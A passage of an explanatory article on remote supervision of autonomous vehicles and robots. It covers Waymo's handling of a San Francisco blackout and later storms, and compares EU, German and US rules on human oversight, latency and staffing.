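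A single traffic signal may appear dark because it has failed or because the car's cameras can't see it properly. If the whole district has lost power, signal failure becomes much more likely. Waymo can send news of the outage to every car at once without using any agent's time, but that news doesn't show whether a junction is clear or whether a police officer is directing traffic, as officers did that day. The car also has to detect when the power comes back.

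An agent could confirm once that a signal is off, and the answer could apply to every Waymo car that reaches the junction in the next 10 minutes. With 200 dark junctions, this would require 20 answers a minute, however many cars were on the road. But a wrong answer would also reach every car. A shared mistake could send dozens of cars through a junction, whereas an agent's mistake in Austin sent one car past a school bus. Shared answers should therefore cover only facts that are the same for every car, and each car should still check for traffic and pedestrians.

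**Reserve staff.** At five cars per agent, 800 cars need 160 agents, 90 more than in the example. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Reserve staff can help with almost any kind of surge, but only if they are ready within minutes, because someone who takes half an hour to log on would start long after the queue had formed.

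A robotaxi company can park some of its cars before its remote agents are overloaded, much as power companies use load shedding, disconnecting some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. In the example, removing 450 of the 800 cars would end the sustained queue. Philip Koopman told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble.

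Suspending the service leaves people without transport, possibly when they need it most, since some rail services were also cut back that day. It also takes time, because cars with passengers have to finish their trips. Cars returning to a depot may have to cross more dark junctions, so parking nearby is often better.

Regional information and group decisions are the most efficient remedies for a blackout because the staff's work no longer grows with the number of cars. But they only help if someone has identified the cause. Reserve staff and early suspension are still necessary for unforeseen surges.

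### What Waymo changed, and what happened next

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out. At the March hearing, it also described a system for handling the most urgent problems first, more training for hotline staff, and better staffing for major incidents. It could not say how many people it had added and would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software.

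Later events in 2026 had other causes, so they don't show whether the changes for dark signals worked. On 4 July, more than 100,000 people gathered for fireworks in San Francisco. According to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, several autonomous vehicles stalled in traffic lanes and some reportedly ran out of battery power. Tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic, and some removals took three to four hours. A car that stops to wait for help can therefore become harder to remove as time passes.

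Other companies' cars can also stop together. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions that at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis halted in traffic in a Chinese city in April.

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). But Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that cars had already blocked junctions when Waymo paused service at about 11 a.m.

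Five days later, Waymo announced a pause before the next storm arrived, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. This is the clearest sign that the company now suspends service earlier. But Waymo can see a storm forecast days ahead, while a substation fire comes without warning, so in another blackout it would have to act on its new alert within minutes to stop the queue from forming.

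## Laws on remote supervision

At the time of the San Francisco blackout, Waymo alone decided how many remote staff to employ and when its cars should wait for them. Lawmakers have begun to regulate these decisions. The table compares four European rules.

| Rule | Applies | What the machine must do alone | What the person may do | Delay | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machines | From 20 January 2027 | All safety functions | Stop it, start it, move it to safety | No figure | No limit |
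| German law on driverless vehicles | Since 2021 | All driving, including reaching a minimal risk condition | Approve or specify manoeuvres, deactivate | Vehicle must leave enough time | No fixed ratio |
| German ordinance on remote driving | Since December 2025, for five years | Stop safely when necessary | Drive | Defined in metres travelled | "Sufficient" drivers |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Depends on the product | Understand, override, stop | No figure | No general limit |

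### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. It covers factory robots and warehouse vehicles but excludes most road vehicles, aircraft and military machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French workplace-risk organisation, confirms that the regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027. The older Machinery Directive therefore still applies in December 2026.

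The regulation has special rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which can ensure its own safety in its working area without an operator's constant involvement. A supervisor oversees the machine remotely, but doesn't have to watch it all the time. The rules divide the work as follows:

- **What the supervisor sees.** The information must give "a complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention, including impending ones.
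- **What the supervisor commands.** The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands may work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or on a screen, and its protective devices are working.
- **What the machine does alone.** The control system must perform the safety functions "by itself", even when it is carrying out a supervisor's order. The machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment requires it.

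Suppose an autonomous cart stops in front of a fallen pallet in a warehouse. The supervisor receives an alert, checks the aisle on camera and sends the cart to a parking bay. If someone steps out on the way, the cart has to detect them and stop without waiting for a command.

Read literally, the limits on commands also block the remote stop when the camera fails, although stopping an unseen machine is usually safer than letting it continue. They apparently also prevent a supervisor from drawing a new route around the pallet so that the cart can keep working. The manufacturer might have to provide a separate remote-control mode for this, in which the person would count as a driver.

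The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. A cart that loses its link would therefore presumably have to stop, but the rules do not specify how soon. For remote-controlled machines, the regulation requires an automatic stop if no validation signal arrives "within a specified time", but leaves the manufacturer to set that time. A machine moving at 1.5 m/s travels 0.45 m before a 0.3 s timer expires, and 3 m before a 2 s timer does.

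Remote-controlled machines must also stop "automatically and immediately" when the driver loses control. For a humanoid, the sensible reading is that the robot must immediately begin to stop while keeping its balance. The rule cannot mean cutting the power, because the regulation separately requires that swings of a moving machine's centre of gravity do not affect its stability. This reading matters because the planned ISO standard for balancing robots excludes those that a person steers the whole time.

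### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since it amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021. A person called the technical supervisor replaces the driver. When the law was still a proposal, the consultancy Rödl & Partner explained that the supervisor could only approve manoeuvres, specify them or deactivate the vehicle. The vehicle plans and carries out all steering and braking itself.

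Suppose a lorry blocks the lane, and the only way past it crosses a solid line:

1. The vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, so it enters a minimal risk condition.
2. It proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it.
3. The supervisor approves the proposal, specifies another manoeuvre or leaves the vehicle where it is.
4. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre, the vehicle checks it and must refuse if carrying it out would endanger anyone.

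The vehicle must also reach a minimal risk condition by itself if the radio link breaks or the supervisor deactivates it. Deactivation therefore starts a controlled stop rather than just switching off the driving software. The German parliament, the Bundestag, defined this condition as a standstill in the safest possible place, which is stricter than the industry definition, which requires only a stable stop. If someone is trapped under the vehicle, the safest possible place is usually where the vehicle already stands.

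The Act requires the vehicle to alert the supervisor early enough to leave sufficient time for a decision, but it doesn't specify a number of seconds. These rules suit a vehicle that has already stopped. They offer less protection against a supervisor's wrong answer, because the vehicle can reject a manoeuvre only if it detects the danger. In Austin, the Waymo car had requested help with the school bus because its software was uncertain.

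The Act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, but supervisors have a personal interest in adequate staffing. A 2026 paper from the German Bundestag lists the technical supervisor as a new party who can be liable for accidents, and a supervisor with hundreds of requests waiting, as in the blackout, could not assess each one promptly.

### Germany's rules on remote driving

Separate rules apply when a distant person steers. The *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025) treats this person as the driver for as long as they are controlling the vehicle or should be. The law firm CMS describes the ordinance as a five-year trial that began on 1 December 2025 (*Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*). One planned use is a Berlin car-sharing service that delivers rental cars to customers'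 doors, according to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*.

German law requires a remote driver to be at least 21, to have held the right licence for three years and to work for the vehicle's keeper, the person or company responsible for it. The driver's training must cover the causes and effects of latency and how to compensate for it. The driver and the control station must be in Germany, so Waymo's staff in the Philippines, who give advice but do not drive, could not legally drive vehicles in Germany from there.

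The keeper needs one permit for the vehicle and another for the area where it will drive. The authority that approves the area must confirm that there are enough qualified remote drivers and can temporarily require a safety driver on board. In practice, each moving car needs its own remote driver.

The ordinance defines delay as a distance, the *Fahrtverzug*. This is how many metres the car travels without the remote driver's control because of latency in the data transmission:

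Fahrtverzug = speed × transmission delay

Distance is a better measure than time because the same delay is more dangerous at higher speed. But if "data transmission" means only the network, the measure leaves out most of the delay. In Luxembourg, the uplink and downlink took about 25 ms of the 499 ms total. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.35 m in 25 ms and 6.9 m in 499 ms. If the driver takes another 1.5 s to react to a surprise, the car travels almost 28 m before it responds.

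The ordinance also requires each keeper to commission independent research into the effects on traffic and on remote drivers, and into whether the ordinance's requirements are useful. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration. If the authorities publish these reports, the findings could supply some of the evidence missing from the debate over the 300 ms figure.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

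Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include AI used as a safety component in certain products. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally,
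- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse that output, and
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. A type of system already on sale by the relevant date generally needs to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

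The 2026 regulation also stopped Article 14 from applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on how the Commission words them. Until they apply, robot manufacturers have no direct duty under Article 14, but from January 2027 they must follow the Machinery Regulation's own rules on supervision. AI in a surgical robot could still fall directly under Article 14, because the 2026 regulation did not make the same change for medical devices.

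The 2026 regulation also narrows the definition of a safety component. A component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A camera program that detects people and stops a robot would have a safety function. A program that only shortens the robot's route would not, but it would still count as a safety component if its failure endangered people.

### Is a stop button enough?

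Suppose a manufacturer gives the remote supervisor of a robot arm a stop button and claims that this satisfies the aim of Article 14. The arm swings through its working area every 10 s, and a software fault makes each swing hit the place where a person is standing. The fault becomes visible 0.4 s before the first impact. A remote supervisor needs 0.83 to 1.33 s to respond, so the button can prevent the second blow but not the first.

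The supervisor has therefore reduced the total harm, which is part of the article's aim, but has not prevented the first injury. A balancing humanoid is a harder case, because stopping it after a fall may not prevent any further harm.

Human oversight under Article 14 is only one of several duties in the AI Act. The Act separately requires risk management and robustness, and the article itself asks for oversight that is appropriate and proportionate. The Act can therefore reasonably be read as leaving fast hazards to automatic protection and everything else to the stop button, as long as the manufacturer actually provides that protection. The manufacturer should not list the button as the safeguard against a hazard that no supervisor could stop in time.

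An assessor could check this by asking, for each hazard, how much time is available and how long a slow intervention takes. If the intervention takes longer than the time available, the assessor should not credit the button with preventing that hazard, but can still credit it with limiting the consequences.

The wording about a safe state also matters, because cutting power to a walking humanoid does not lead to a safe state, and neither does pulling a car over with a person underneath it. The button must therefore start a stop that suits the machine's situation, and software on the machine has to carry it out.

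### The United States

US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards without prior approval from a regulator. No federal standard sets a maximum latency for remote assistance or a minimum number of staff, as Senator Markey's office acknowledged when it called for federal benchmarks. NHTSA can investigate dangerous remote assistance and seek a recall if it finds a safety defect, but it usually acts only after something has gone wrong, as in the Cruise and Waymo recalls.

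California requires driverless cars to have permits and a communication link through which remote staff can follow the car's status and speak to passengers. From July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024, also requires companies to provide a dedicated telephone line for emergency services. When officials send an electronic order to keep out of an area, the law also requires the company to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

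The two-minute limit addresses one problem from the blackout, when Waymo's cars obstructed firefighters. It covers only how soon the company must instruct its cars, so a car stuck behind others in a junction may take much longer to leave.

US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules have long required the pilot of a small drone to keep it in sight and fly only one at a time, unless the agency grants a waiver. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, at or below 400 ft. The proposed rules would replace many individual waivers and allow drones weighing up to 1,320 lb (about 600 kg).

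The proposal creates two roles. An operations supervisor is responsible for the safety of the whole operation, including its staff and procedures. A flight coordinator oversees individual flights and intervenes when necessary. The drone flies a largely automated route and must follow a planned response if it loses its link, such as landing at a chosen site. The final requirements can differ from the proposal.

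This is closer to how Ingenuity flew than to remote piloting, because people choose the conditions for the flight and the aircraft controls itself. A planned response can still fail if circumstances change. For example, a landing site that was empty at takeoff may have people on it when the link breaks, so the drone also needs a way to check the site or choose another.

### The case for numerical limits

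Numerical limits are easy to enforce. An inspector can measure whether commands arrive within 300 ms or count the cars each person oversees, but experts may disagree about whether a company's arrangements are "safe". Limits also stop companies from competing by cutting staff. For years before the Überlingen collision, Zurich's air traffic managers tolerated leaving one controller alone at night, a practice that a required minimum of two controllers on duty would have prohibited.

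A single limit on delay would mean little until regulators defined how to measure it, because the robotaxi companies reported their delays in different ways. Even then, a fixed limit in milliseconds would be too strict for slow cars and too lax for fast ones.

For remote driving, regulators could cap the distance travelled during the delay, as the German definition makes possible. If *D* is the longest acceptable distance and τ the current delay, then

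highest permitted speed = D / τ

With D = 2 m, a car could travel at 72 km/h when the delay is 0.1 s, but only at 18 km/h when the delay is 0.4 s. The car would have to measure the delay continuously and slow down by itself when it rises. The measurement would have to include all the equipment delays that a narrow reading of the German definition leaves out. During a stall of 4 s, the formula allows only 1.8 km/h, so in practice the car would have to stop.

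The ratio of machines to people is a worse basis for a limit. The invented blackout example had about 11 cars per agent, which would comply with a limit of 20, yet each request waited 3.2 minutes. In normal operation, 43 cars per agent caused almost no wait. A ratio strict enough for the blackout would leave most staff idle on ordinary days.

A limit on waiting time would adapt to demand. To keep the average wait in the example to 1 minute, the company could increase the number of agents from 70 to 115, reduce the number of cars on the road from 800 to 490, or make the cars request help less often. The last option needs monitoring, because a company could also meet the limit by making its cars proceed when they should request help.

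### The case for safe behaviour without the link

The alternative to a latency limit is to require the machine to stay safe when nobody responds. The Machinery Regulation and the German law on driverless vehicles both take this approach. It protects people even when the connection is lost completely, which a latency limit can't do, and it doesn't become outdated as networks improve.

Regulators can test this duty by cutting the link at random moments, delaying answers by several seconds, sending wrong answers, and recording what the machine does. A machine that depends on a quick human response will fail some of these trials even if its average latency is low.

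Its weakness is that a company may define safety too narrowly. A robotaxi that stops in a junction without hitting anyone can still block a fire engine. A robotaxi that behaves safely when no remote human answers may also behave unsafely after a wrong answer, as happened in Austin.

The stronger case is for laws that make safe behaviour the basic duty and add numerical limits where people depend on a timely human response. Remote driving needs a limit on distance travelled, because the driver is part of the control loop. Remote assistance needs limits on waiting times during surges, on the age of the information behind an answer, and on how long a stopped vehicle may block a road. Regulators could set provisional limits and revise them as companies report results, provided that companies meeting the limits must still show that their machines are safe without the link.
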